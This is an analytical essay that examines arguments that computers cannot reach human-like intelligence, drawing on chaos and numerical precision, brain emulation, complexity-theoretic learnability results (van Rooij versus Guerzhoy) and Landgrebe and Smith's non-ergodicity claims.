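*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes the third kind of network as equivalent to a Turing machine with *advice*. For each length of input, the machine receives extra symbols, which can depend on the length but not on the particular input. This is enough to solve a version of the halting problem. If we number all the programs and represent program n by a row of n marks, there is only one input of each length, so a single symbol of advice can encode whether that program halts.

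The network gets its advice from a weight. In a simplified version, the weight is the binary number 0.b₁b₂b₃…, where bₙ is 1 if program number n halts and 0 if it doesn't. By doubling this number repeatedly, the network can bring any digit to the front and read it. The weight therefore contains the answers to infinitely many halting questions before the network starts. The logician Martin Davis, a critic of hypercomputation, objected that these networks produce non-computable results only because someone has put a non-computable number into them.

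Noise also limits the precision a neuron can use. A neuron's voltage varies over a range of about a tenth of a volt. If noise disturbs it by only a millionth of a volt, the neuron has about 100,000 distinguishable levels, or about 17 binary digits. To use the hundredth binary digit, it would have to hold its voltage steady to one part in 10^30. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, for common kinds of noise, even a tiny amount reduces such networks to the power of finite automata. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format for scientific calculation, stores 53 significant binary digits, far more than a neuron this noisy could use.

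### How chaos magnifies small errors

In a chaotic system, though, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so differences too small to measure now can determine what happens later. Suppose they grow by a factor of e (about 2.718) per unit of time. A rounding error of 10^-16, typical of double precision, then grows to 10^-16 × e^t after time t. It reaches 1 when t = 16 × ln 10, or about 37 units. By then the error is as large as the quantity itself, and the simulation no longer indicates where the real system is. Doubling the number of decimal digits extends this time to only about 74 units.

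A computer can still follow a chaotic path with a modest amount of computation if the equations and the exact starting point are known. In this example, each extra unit of time requires less than half a decimal digit of additional precision. *Influence of round-off errors on the reliability of numerical simulations* (2017) describes a calculation for the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system that began as a simplified model of the atmosphere. The calculation used 4,180-digit arithmetic to follow one path reliably to time 10,000, and a second calculation with 4,515 digits confirmed the result. So chaos alone does not make a path non-computable, or even intractable.

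Nobody could measure a brain's starting state that precisely. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cites an experiment on connected guinea pig neurons in which uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, an error in the 53rd binary digit would grow large enough to change the first digit in a quarter to half a second. Molecular noise in the cells is much larger than that error, so it would reach the first digit sooner. A second guinea pig brain in nearly the same state would therefore diverge from the first at least as quickly as a good simulation would.

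This is why people who simulate chaotic systems usually aim to get the statistics right rather than the exact paths. A climate model can't predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2050, but it may give a good estimate of how often it will rain there. Likewise, a simulated brain only has to behave as some possible person might. Digital computers can get even the statistics wrong, however, and this is the more serious objection from chaos.

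### A simple rule that computers get wrong

The *doubling map*, written x → 2x mod 1, is one of the simplest chaotic systems. It starts with a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes the digit that has crossed the point. For example, 11/16 is 0.1011 in binary, and it goes as follows:

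0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1 → 0

Almost every real number has an endless, patternless string of binary digits, so its path never settles, and over time it visits every part of the interval equally often. But every number in a computer's memory has a finite string of digits, and when they run out, the path reaches 0 and stays there. Li (2004), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, proved that in double precision a random starting number reaches 0 after about 53 steps on average, and that none takes more than 1,074.

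The computer performs each doubling without rounding error, so the only error is in the starting number. For instance, 1/3 should alternate forever between 1/3 and 2/3, but its binary expansion, 0.010101…, never ends, and the computer has to cut it off.

The simulation isn't hard to repair. *Ergodic Sensitivity Analysis of One-Dimensional Chaotic Maps* (2020) suggests replacing the 1 in "mod 1" with 1 − 10^-6. Another fix is to add a random binary digit to the end of the number after each step. The computer then holds the first 53 binary digits of each point on a genuine path that starts from a real number with random digits, and the long-run statistics are correct. In a physical system, the digits too small to measure are effectively random anyway. Chaos can amplify their effects until they are measurable, but it can't make the digits encode answers to the halting problem.

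### Wrong statistics in simulated chaos

*A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) studied the more general rule x → βx mod 1 for many values of the multiplier β, because the doubling map could be a special case in which the rule multiplies by two and computers work in binary. Mathematicians know exactly how often a typical path of this system visits each part of the interval, so simulations can be checked against the correct answer.

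A computer has finitely many numbers available, so any simulation that follows a fixed rule must eventually return to a number it has already visited and then repeat the same cycle forever. Only about a billion 32-bit numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the team was able to find every cycle and the share of starting points that lead to it. They then calculated the averages of x, x² and so on up to x^100 that an infinitely long simulation with infinitely many starting points would give.

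| Multiplier β | Longest cycle (steps) | Largest error in the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Even whole numbers | 1 (stuck at zero) | Completely wrong |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 2 to 4 million | Small, but about 100 times the rounding error |
| 3/2 | 11,050 | About 7.5% |
| 4/3 | 3,567 | About 14% |

The fractional multipliers are the most worrying because their results look plausible. Boghosian and colleagues also explain why the *shadowing lemma*, a standard reassurance, fails here. According to this theorem, a computed path in certain chaotic systems always stays close to some true path, but that true path may be very unusual. For example, staying at zero forever is a true path of the doubling map, but its statistics are nothing like those of a typical path.

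Their averages are for infinitely long simulations, but the problem can start much earlier. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, started four chaotic maps with the correct distribution of points and measured how far the simulated distribution drifted from it. For one of them, x → 4x(1 − x), the error passed 1% of the interval's length after 381 steps with 24 significant binary digits, after 12 steps with 11 digits, and after 2 steps with 4 digits. When the points were evenly spread at the start instead, the 24-digit version's error was smallest after 95 steps, at about 1/200 of its eventual size. Many short simulations can therefore give better statistics than one long one.

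Coveney told Tufts Now (2019), a university news site, that chaotic behaviour is "richer than any digital computer can capture". Boghosian and colleagues think that higher precision is unlikely to help, because numbers with finitely many digits will always miss most of the true cycles. They enumerated only 32-bit numbers, so this is an extrapolation. Their own data suggest a more hopeful view, because the errors were generally smaller when the longest cycle was longer. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) reports that the longest cycle grows roughly as the square root of how many numbers are available. On that rule, double precision should make it tens of thousands of times longer. Multipliers that are even numbers would still fail, and more digits don't always reduce the error. In one case, Ah-Weng and Coveney found an error six times larger with 24 digits than with 23.

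More realistic systems seem to cause less trouble. In *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision*, Paxton, Chantry and colleagues (2021) simulated the Lorenz equations in several number formats. The 32-bit statistics closely followed the 64-bit ones. With ordinary 16-bit numbers the simulation soon got stuck in a cycle, but it worked well when the computer rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that made the result right on average. Ah-Weng and Coveney accept that low precision has worked well in weather and climate models. They suggest that systems with many variables may be safer because they have far more possible states, so a simulation takes longer to repeat itself. This may also apply to a simulated brain, which would have billions of variables.

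### From simulated chaos to minds

The science writer Highfield, who has written with Coveney, uses the 2019 result to argue against digital minds in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (2026). The article responds partly to a review by MIT researchers, who propose that thought depends on analogue computation through interfering brain waves. Highfield answers the possible objection that a digital computer could simulate these waves by arguing that, given enough time, a digital simulation of chaos can turn into "a different creature altogether".

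His argument is mainly about consciousness, and it concludes only that digital machines may be unable to provide it if it depends on faithfully reproducing the brain's dynamics. Extending the argument to intelligence would require showing that people's abilities depend on statistics that a digital simulation gets wrong. The simulations in the 2019 paper run forever by a fixed rule without any outside influence, whereas a brain constantly receives input from the senses and noise from its own molecules. Both tend to knock a system out of any cycle it falls into, and a simulation can include them.

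The result has even less bearing on programs that don't imitate a brain. Rounding is an error only relative to an exact calculation that the computer is supposed to match. A language model also rounds its numbers, but developers train and test it with the rounding included. If it solves a problem correctly, it doesn't matter that a version with infinitely precise weights would have worded the solution differently.

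### Heninger's argument against brain emulation

Jeffrey Heninger has a more direct argument about brains. In AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, he concludes that emulating a whole brain "seems impossible on a (classical) computer". The reasoning, which *Chaos in Humans* sets out in more detail, goes like this:

1. Heat and quantum effects make the motion of atoms in the brain unpredictable.
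2. Chaos can amplify small differences, and it can occur in the brain at every scale, from single cells upwards.
3. If some intermediate scale were not chaotic, the fluctuations below it would average out there. A model could start at that scale and ignore the atoms. Computer chips have such a scale, because engineers take great care to make every bit a definite 0 or 1 whatever its atoms are doing.
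4. Brains have no such scale, so microscopic fluctuations can affect what a person does.
5. A model that leaves out the microscopic details will therefore be inadequate, and a model that includes them is out of reach.

There is good evidence for step 2. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a neuron's membrane have chaotic solutions, and one neuron in the spiny lobster can switch between regular and chaotic firing. When a light flashes slowly, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes per second it repeats its response only every two flashes, above 12 only every four, and above 15 its response is chaotic. For the brain as a whole, researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings show chaos or just noise.

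Step 4 needs an unbroken chain of amplification from atoms to behaviour. AI Impacts calls such a chain "hard to show" but considers it likely for some parts of the brain in some circumstances. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that the human brain amplifies quantum effects the way birds' magnetic sense seems to.

Even if step 4 is true, step 5 doesn't follow. The fluctuations might affect which of several reasonable things a person does without affecting how well they do it. A simulation could then replace the fluctuations with random numbers and behave as a person might. Heninger disagrees, because he doesn't think a complicated deterministic system with a simple random number generator can model a complicated indeterministic one well. He also says some quantum effects in biology can't be fully captured by setting a few large-scale parameters. That would be a serious problem if such effects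 shaped human thought, but he doesn't identify one that does.

These fluctuations also may not matter much to intelligence, because being good at something usually means getting it right reliably. An engineer who can calculate the load on a bridge gets the same answer on Monday and Tuesday, although the atoms in her brain are moving differently. So her brain must somehow shield this calculation from the fluctuations, even if it has no single scale that shields everything. AI Impacts describes an experiment on rabbits that fits this. Activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit encounters a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular rhythm specific to that smell.

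AI Impacts takes the rabbits as a sign that chaos can be useful, because a chaotic system contains many unstable rhythms that could each store a memory. If so, a program could use chaos the same way, since computers can produce it too. But chaos by itself doesn't explain how anyone designs a rocket. An algorithm works because its steps pick out good ideas from an enormous number of bad ones, and adding unpredictability to a bad algorithm rarely makes it a good one. Someone who thinks neurons have an advantage over chips needs to say which part of the work neurons do better. Neurons might, for example, solve some difficult subproblem very quickly because their chemistry happens to suit it, but that would be a claim about how much computation a chip needs to do the same work.

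Heninger considers AGI more plausible than brain emulation, but still "extraordinarily difficult or impossible", partly because people can choose their own goals, create new skills and respond to completely new situations. None of these abilities obviously requires chaos, so he would need a separate argument to show that digital computers would struggle to match them. Despite his view of AGI, Heninger supports slowing AI development.

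### Whether digital computing is too inefficient

A weaker claim is that digital computers could do what brains do, but that making them do so would be impractical. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if people could feasibly implement a formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and if that description accounts for everything we know the system can do.

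She thinks no description of the brain is both rich enough and feasible to simulate. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they leave out the chemical signals between and inside cells. A description of every relevant molecule might be rich enough, but simulating even one circuit of neurons that way would take too much computing.

She gives the example of a person signalling with one arm. In a digital code the arm is either up or down, which gives one bit. But if an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm can send four bits, which would otherwise take four arms. Noise limits this approach, because each further bit requires the observer to distinguish twice as many angles, whereas a digital code needs only one more arm. This is why engineers who want high precision use digital circuits, even though they need more resources. The engineers must also use energy to stop heat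 and other physical influences from changing the bits.

She argues that brains could not have evolved with such waste. Brains had to do as much as possible with little energy, so they came to use whatever chemical and physical properties their cells already had. Other materials don't have those properties, so copying the brain's functions in them takes a lot of energy. A human brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about 2 million.

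The argument plausibly explains why brains are so efficient, but it doesn't establish that the digital alternative is unaffordable. Two megawatts is about 120,000 times what a brain uses, yet at ten cents per kilowatt-hour it costs $200 an hour. Whether simulating the chemistry would cost vastly more depends on how much of it a model needs. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't settled this, and cites a study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. The success of the 2024 fruit fly model also suggests that a model can leave out much of the chemistry.

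Her conclusion also covers only "human-like AGI", by which she means a system that has consciousness and understanding and works by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She allows that digital networks may come to have, or may already have, an "alien form of information processing" that we might want to call intelligence. Such a system could still be AGI.

She thinks the only feasible route to the human-like kind is probably synthetic biology, using living cells. She leaves it to future work to estimate how much computing a chemically realistic model of a neural circuit would take. That estimate would help show whether the obstacle is today's energy supply, which could grow, or a need for energy on a cosmic scale.

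## The claim that learning human-like intelligence is computationally intractable

Even if a digital computer could run a human-like mind efficiently, someone would still have to find the program. Developers now do this mostly by machine learning, in which they choose a general design with many adjustable numbers and a computer tunes the numbers to fit examples. In 2024 a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij published what they describe as a proof that this method can't produce a human-like mind in any feasible amount of time. Their theorem is about the time needed to find the program, so it would hold even if the program itself ran quickly.

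### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists measure the efficiency of an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size n of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2. For an input of size 100, n^2 is 10,000 steps. By contrast, 2^n is about 10^30 steps, which would take a computer that does a billion steps per second about 40 trillion years.

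Theorists usually count a problem as tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, but this is only a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is useless, while one that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is manageable until n reaches about 30,000.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved the NP-hardness of *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Many other problems that people already believed intractable turned out to be equivalent to it. According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical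 difficulty* (2024), this helped establish NP-hardness as a sufficient reason to call a problem intractable.

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time methods, though most experts believe they do. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a post from a blog on complexity theory, says there is no viable approach to settling the question. Van Rooij's theorem depends on this conjecture, but that isn't a good reason to dismiss the theorem, since much of modern encryption would also fail if the conjecture were false.

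More importantly, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the conjecture is true, no fast method gives the right answer for *every* input, but a fast method might still be right for every input that anyone cares about.

### A hard problem that computers solve every day

Here is a small satisfiability problem, in which all four conditions have to hold:

- a or b
- not-a or c
- not-b or c
- not-c or d

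A truth table for four variables has 16 rows. Instead of checking them all, a solver can guess that a is true. The second condition then forces c to be true, the fourth forces d to be true, and all the conditions are satisfied whether b is true or false. If we extend the chain in the same way to 300 variables, the table becomes far too long to check, but the solver still makes one guess and follows the consequences.

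This example is easy because each condition has only two variables, and a polynomial-time method exists for all such formulas. With three variables per condition, the problem is NP-hard.

Chip designers use satisfiability to look for errors. Each variable stands for the signal on a wire, and the formula is satisfiable if some input makes the chip give a wrong result. A circuit component whose output c is on exactly when a and b are both on becomes three conditions: "not-c or a", "not-c or b", and "c or not-a or not-b". The last has three variables, so the guarantee no longer applies. But most wires depend on a few others in a simple way, so one guess still settles many variables. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a condition that rules out that combination. Such solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands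 of variables, and sometimes millions.

The same solvers can fail on a random formula with fewer than a thousand variables if it has about 4.3 three-variable conditions per variable. Industrial formulas are much larger but have structure that the solvers can exploit.

### The learning problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They also give her perfect data and let her use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. If her task is intractable even under these conditions, they argue, real engineers must have a harder one.

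They call the task AI-by-Learning and define it as follows:

- A situation s is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour b is a string of m binary digits.
- For each situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B is human-like, meaning that people might behave that way in that situation.
- Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D, but each one takes time.
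- She must find a program of at most K digits that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance.

Chance here means choosing a behaviour at random, which succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program has to beat this by a "non-negligible" margin ε(n), one that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, four of which are human-like, and situations are n = 1,000 digits long. Chance is then about 0.3906%. With a margin of 1/n^2, or one in a million, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only about 0.3907% of the time. Her method doesn't have to work every time, only with non-negligible probability.

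### The reduction

To show that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given examples drawn from a distribution of n-digit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either an efficient program of at most k digits predicts every label, or no program of that size beats guessing by more than 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this margin is only 1/2^100.

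The two possibilities could hardly be more different, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Now suppose someone has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the human-like behaviour. Set the size limit K to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on new examples.
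3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a non-negligible chance of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. If no perfect program exists, no program clearly beats guessing, so M can't find one. Running M enough times will therefore very probably show whether a perfect program exists. If M were fast, this would be a fast, randomised method for solving an NP-hard problem, which almost nobody thinks is possible.

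### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They infer that companies have no basis for calling AGI inevitable, because anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a feasible way to carry it out. They also make the much stronger claim that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language or reasoning. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people don't test them hard enough. However much these systems improve, they argue, they will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations".

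Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building the capacities separately wouldn't help. If it were feasible to learn each part and to join the parts, it would be feasible to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The first conclusion is reasonable even without the theorem, because nobody has proved that machine learning will lead to AGI. But people often expect a search to succeed without being able to prove that it will, and they are often right, as chip designers are when they run a satisfiability solver. Showing that this expectation is mistaken for AGI requires the second conclusion to be true.

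### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) points out that D has two meanings in the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour when Dr. Ingenia first appears, but in the proof M has to work on whatever distributions Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

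A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well but fail on those other distributions. The proof would not apply to such a method, because step 1 of the reduction requires M to work on those distributions too. If AI-by-Learning instead means learning from any distribution, Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can succeed. But then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

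He supports this with a *reductio* based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. We could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the right label for an ImageNet photograph" throughout the proof, and the mathematics would stay the same. The proof would then imply that no feasible method can learn to label the photographs, but a neural network learned to do this well in 2012.

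The network succeeded because photographs have structure. Objects are made of parts, and a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. The network's design suited this structure, so training didn't have to search through all possible programs. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some patterns over others an *inductive bias*. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

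Guerzhoy knows of no proof that nobody will ever find the right inductive biases for AGI, though perhaps nobody ever will. Such a proof would first need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. He doesn't claim that AGI is learnable.

One might repair the theorem by arguing that human behaviour contains the hard cases. With pencil and paper, people can follow any algorithm, so data about people could in principle include the outputs of arbitrary programs. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include a person's working, and may be unnatural if they don't. For example, a learner can't learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but neither could another person. He also suspects that people mostly follow algorithms that are already known or close to known ones, and a learner could find the code for many of these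 in its training data.

The intractability claim still seems to be unproven. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. It concludes that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proofs, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because worst-case results don't cover the average case. It still recommends stating them formally, because this reveals hidden assumptions and shows what evidence would count for or against them.

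### A bar that one line of code can clear

The low standard of success makes the theorem look very strong, but also makes it easy to check against real human behaviour. Suppose each behaviour is a typed reply of 100 characters, drawn from 30 symbols that include a space to fill out short replies. There are about 10^148 possible replies, nearly all gibberish. Even if people might sensibly give 10^30 different replies in each situation, a random choice would succeed about once in 10^118 attempts. A program that always answers "I don't know" would succeed far more often.

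Van Rooij and colleagues can't be right that every AI produced in practice fails to meet their low standard. On the distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, no stock answer works, and the labels look random to a learner that hasn't found the hidden pattern.

A more sensible standard would require human-like behaviour nearly all the time. This is much harder to meet, and today's systems might fail it. But the theorem gives no reason to think that learning *human* behaviour to that standard is intractable, because the proof is still about arbitrary distributions.

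Dr. Ingenia also has to reproduce what people might do, whereas AGI requires only equal performance. She may use any method, but she learns about D only by drawing examples from it. Real developers can also let a system try things and check the results, as when a program plays chess against itself or submits a proof to a proof checker. Brain emulation would use another source of information, the structure of the brain.

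### Evolution and childhood

Human intelligence exists, so some process produced it. If the theorem showed that finding a human-like mind is infeasible, it would seem to imply that evolution could not have produced one, and perhaps that children could not develop one.

van Rooij and colleagues can explain how brains manage to *run*. They allow that all human thinking may be tractable, and say that their result would hold anyway, because it concerns the search for the program. They also distinguish what a cognitive system can compute from what scientists can feasibly reconstruct. This removes any contradiction between the theorem and the existence of brains, but it doesn't explain how evolution carried out the search.

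A better defence is that evolution had an easier task, because it didn't have to match behaviour specified in advance. It kept whatever survived, and the result became the standard for "human-like". An engineer who has to match that standard may face a harder search than evolution did.

*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point about proteins, the chains of molecules that fold into the shapes living things need. In standard simplified models, predicting how an arbitrary chain will fold is NP-hard. Evolution kept only a restricted set of chains that happen to fold well, so its success doesn't show that the general problem is easy. For the same reason, the NP-hardness result is little evidence that folding is hard to predict for the chains evolution kept. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from examples to predict the shapes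 of many natural proteins accurately, although the general problem remains NP-hard.

Children are a more direct challenge to the claim, because they do learn largely from examples of other people's behaviour. If cognition is computation, the theorem applies to a child's brain too, so no child could learn from arbitrary distributions, which is surely true. Children can learn human behaviour because they are born with inductive biases that suit it. Engineers may not have those biases to build into a machine, and it may have taken evolution an immense amount of trial and error to produce them. How much of that work engineers would have to repeat is important, but it can't be inferred from NP-hardness.

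### What a better theorem could show

*10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do, because the theory's results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem as the inputs grow without limit. This goes too far, because van Rooij's theorem also covers randomised methods and very rough approximations, and some problems seem to be hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, which is why encryption works.

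Encryption also suggests how a theorem of this kind could be true of minds. Someone with the key can decrypt a message quickly, but nobody can feasibly work out the key, however many messages they study. Human intelligence might similarly be easy to run but infeasible to learn from behaviour, with something in our genes serving as the key. To establish that, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely and prove that learning it is hard in the typical case. The partial success of systems that learn from human text is some evidence against it, since good encryption doesn't let anyone recover most of a message by studying other messages.

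Even such a proof would only rule out methods that start from examples of behaviour alone and have a reasonable chance of success. It would not rule out finding a working design by luck, or starting with the right inductive biases. People could also still copy the brain's design if biologists could find out what the genes contribute, or read enough of a brain's structure to emulate it.

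## The claim that minds and organisms cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith think that no amount of computing time would produce the right program, because mathematics cannot describe the systems that give rise to intelligence well enough. They first argued this at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument and answer their critics. It runs roughly as follows:

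1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. So a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if it has an adequate model of that system.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing down equations or by training a neural network.
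4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) summarises the seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside keeps the system out of equilibrium. The system also depends on context, is chaotic, and is *non-ergodic*, the feature that matters most in the 2026 paper.

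The obstacle is meant to be the lack of a model, not a lack of speed or hardware. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical, and they say explicitly that they do not consider a complex system's dynamics "uncomputable once known". (They also write that processes nobody can model mathematically "are not computable", but they seem to mean only that a computer would have nothing to run.)

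### Ergodicity and a losing bet

Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In symbols:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of some quantity X over time in a single history, and the right side is its average across all possible histories. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic in this sense. One person who tosses it a million times gets heads about half the time, and so do a million people who toss it once each. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle over time. Heating or shaking the bottle makes the motion non-ergodic.

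They borrow a clearer example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a bet multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% per round. But in the long run each player wins about half of her rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5% of her wealth per round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

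Two rounds show how both can be true. If four players start with $100 each and get the four equally likely results, they end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average has risen to $110.25, although three of them have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. The group's average is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen to a single player.

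### From non-ergodicity to machine learning

Developers train a model f by minimising its average error on n examples:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right output, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from yᵢ. Developers hope that a low average loss on the examples means a low average loss on later cases. Statistical learning theory supports this hope if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution.

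Landgrebe and Smith argue that for human behaviour they never do. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future keeps producing situations that were not in the past data. In a conversation, for example, each remark changes the context and what the speakers intend. However well a model does on its training examples and tests, they say, this provides no guarantee about its performance in the world. They conclude that no one can adequately sample the behaviour that human intelligence generates. (They dismiss high benchmark scores for a related reason, that test questions often leak into the training data.)

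The first problem with this step is that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Suppose a neural network learns to predict a player's next amount of money in Peters's bet from records of the first ten rounds. By round 1,000 the typical player has less than a trillionth of a cent, far below anything in the records. A network that had memorised typical amounts would fail at that point, but one that had learned that each round multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 would still predict as well as possible. The network's success therefore depends on whether the pattern it learned still holds, and the multiplication rule does.

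Landgrebe and Smith say the bet does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. That may be true, but then the obstacle is the lack of regularity, and they would have to show that human life has too little regularity. A new situation usually has a lot in common with old ones. Someone who moves to a foreign city has never seen its streets, but doors still open, shopkeepers still want to be paid, and dropped objects still fall.

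Landgrebe and Smith also move too quickly from "no guarantee" to "impossible". People have no guarantee that what they learned yesterday will work tomorrow, and they often get it wrong. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in 10^30 of these makes sense, that leaves vastly more sentences than anyone has ever written, so language models constantly receive and answer prompts that were not in their training material. The prediction is more plausible if it is about new *kinds* of situation, but what counts as a new kind is much harder to define.

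Finally, a system could keep learning after its developers release it, by adjusting its parameters as new data arrive or by keeping records of what happened and consulting them later. This would not help if the world changed faster than the system could learn, but the same is true of people. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that learning systems could not stay reliable as conditions keep changing. However, their formal argument is about a model trained once on a fixed distribution, so it gives little support for this confidence.

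### Whether people have adequate models

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they say the human brain can do. Simon argues that nobody has this ability if it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people. We pack both sun cream and an umbrella because we can't be sure of the weather, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con-men. If the ability only means getting by with rules of thumb, as people actually do, we have no reason to think a computer would need adequate models of its surroundings to do the same.

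Being a complex system is also not enough to make something good at dealing with other complex systems. Simon points out that a hurricane is complex but doesn't thrive or last very long. He thinks computation is still the best explanation of how a brain puts its complicated dynamics to use.

General intelligence doesn't require a copy of any actual person, which is a reply to the argument that nobody will be able to model the *brain* well enough. Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that no one can build a model of him that would always make his choices.

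An intelligent program might not even have to resemble people in general. Simon compares it to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that rounds the timing of each beat. This loses some of the subtlety of a human drummer, but people still made music with it. If someone argues that a computer can't be intelligent because it can't reproduce human behaviour exactly, they would have to show that the differences make it unintelligent.

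### "No known model" and "no possible model"

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the 2022 book, the computer scientist Rapaport (2024) says he thinks the book conflates the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. The book gives the halting problem as an example of this kind of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He finds a survey of existing methods and their failures, which supports only the claim about currently known mathematics.

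Landgrebe and Smith allow that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model. But they argue that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled this out. Rapaport replies that this is just an appeal to authority. Hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

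He also thinks the book demands perfection. It says, for instance, that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Rapaport thinks that all models leave things out, and that thinking would be impossible if they didn't. Someone flying a hot-air balloon is better off not knowing what each atom of the gas is doing.

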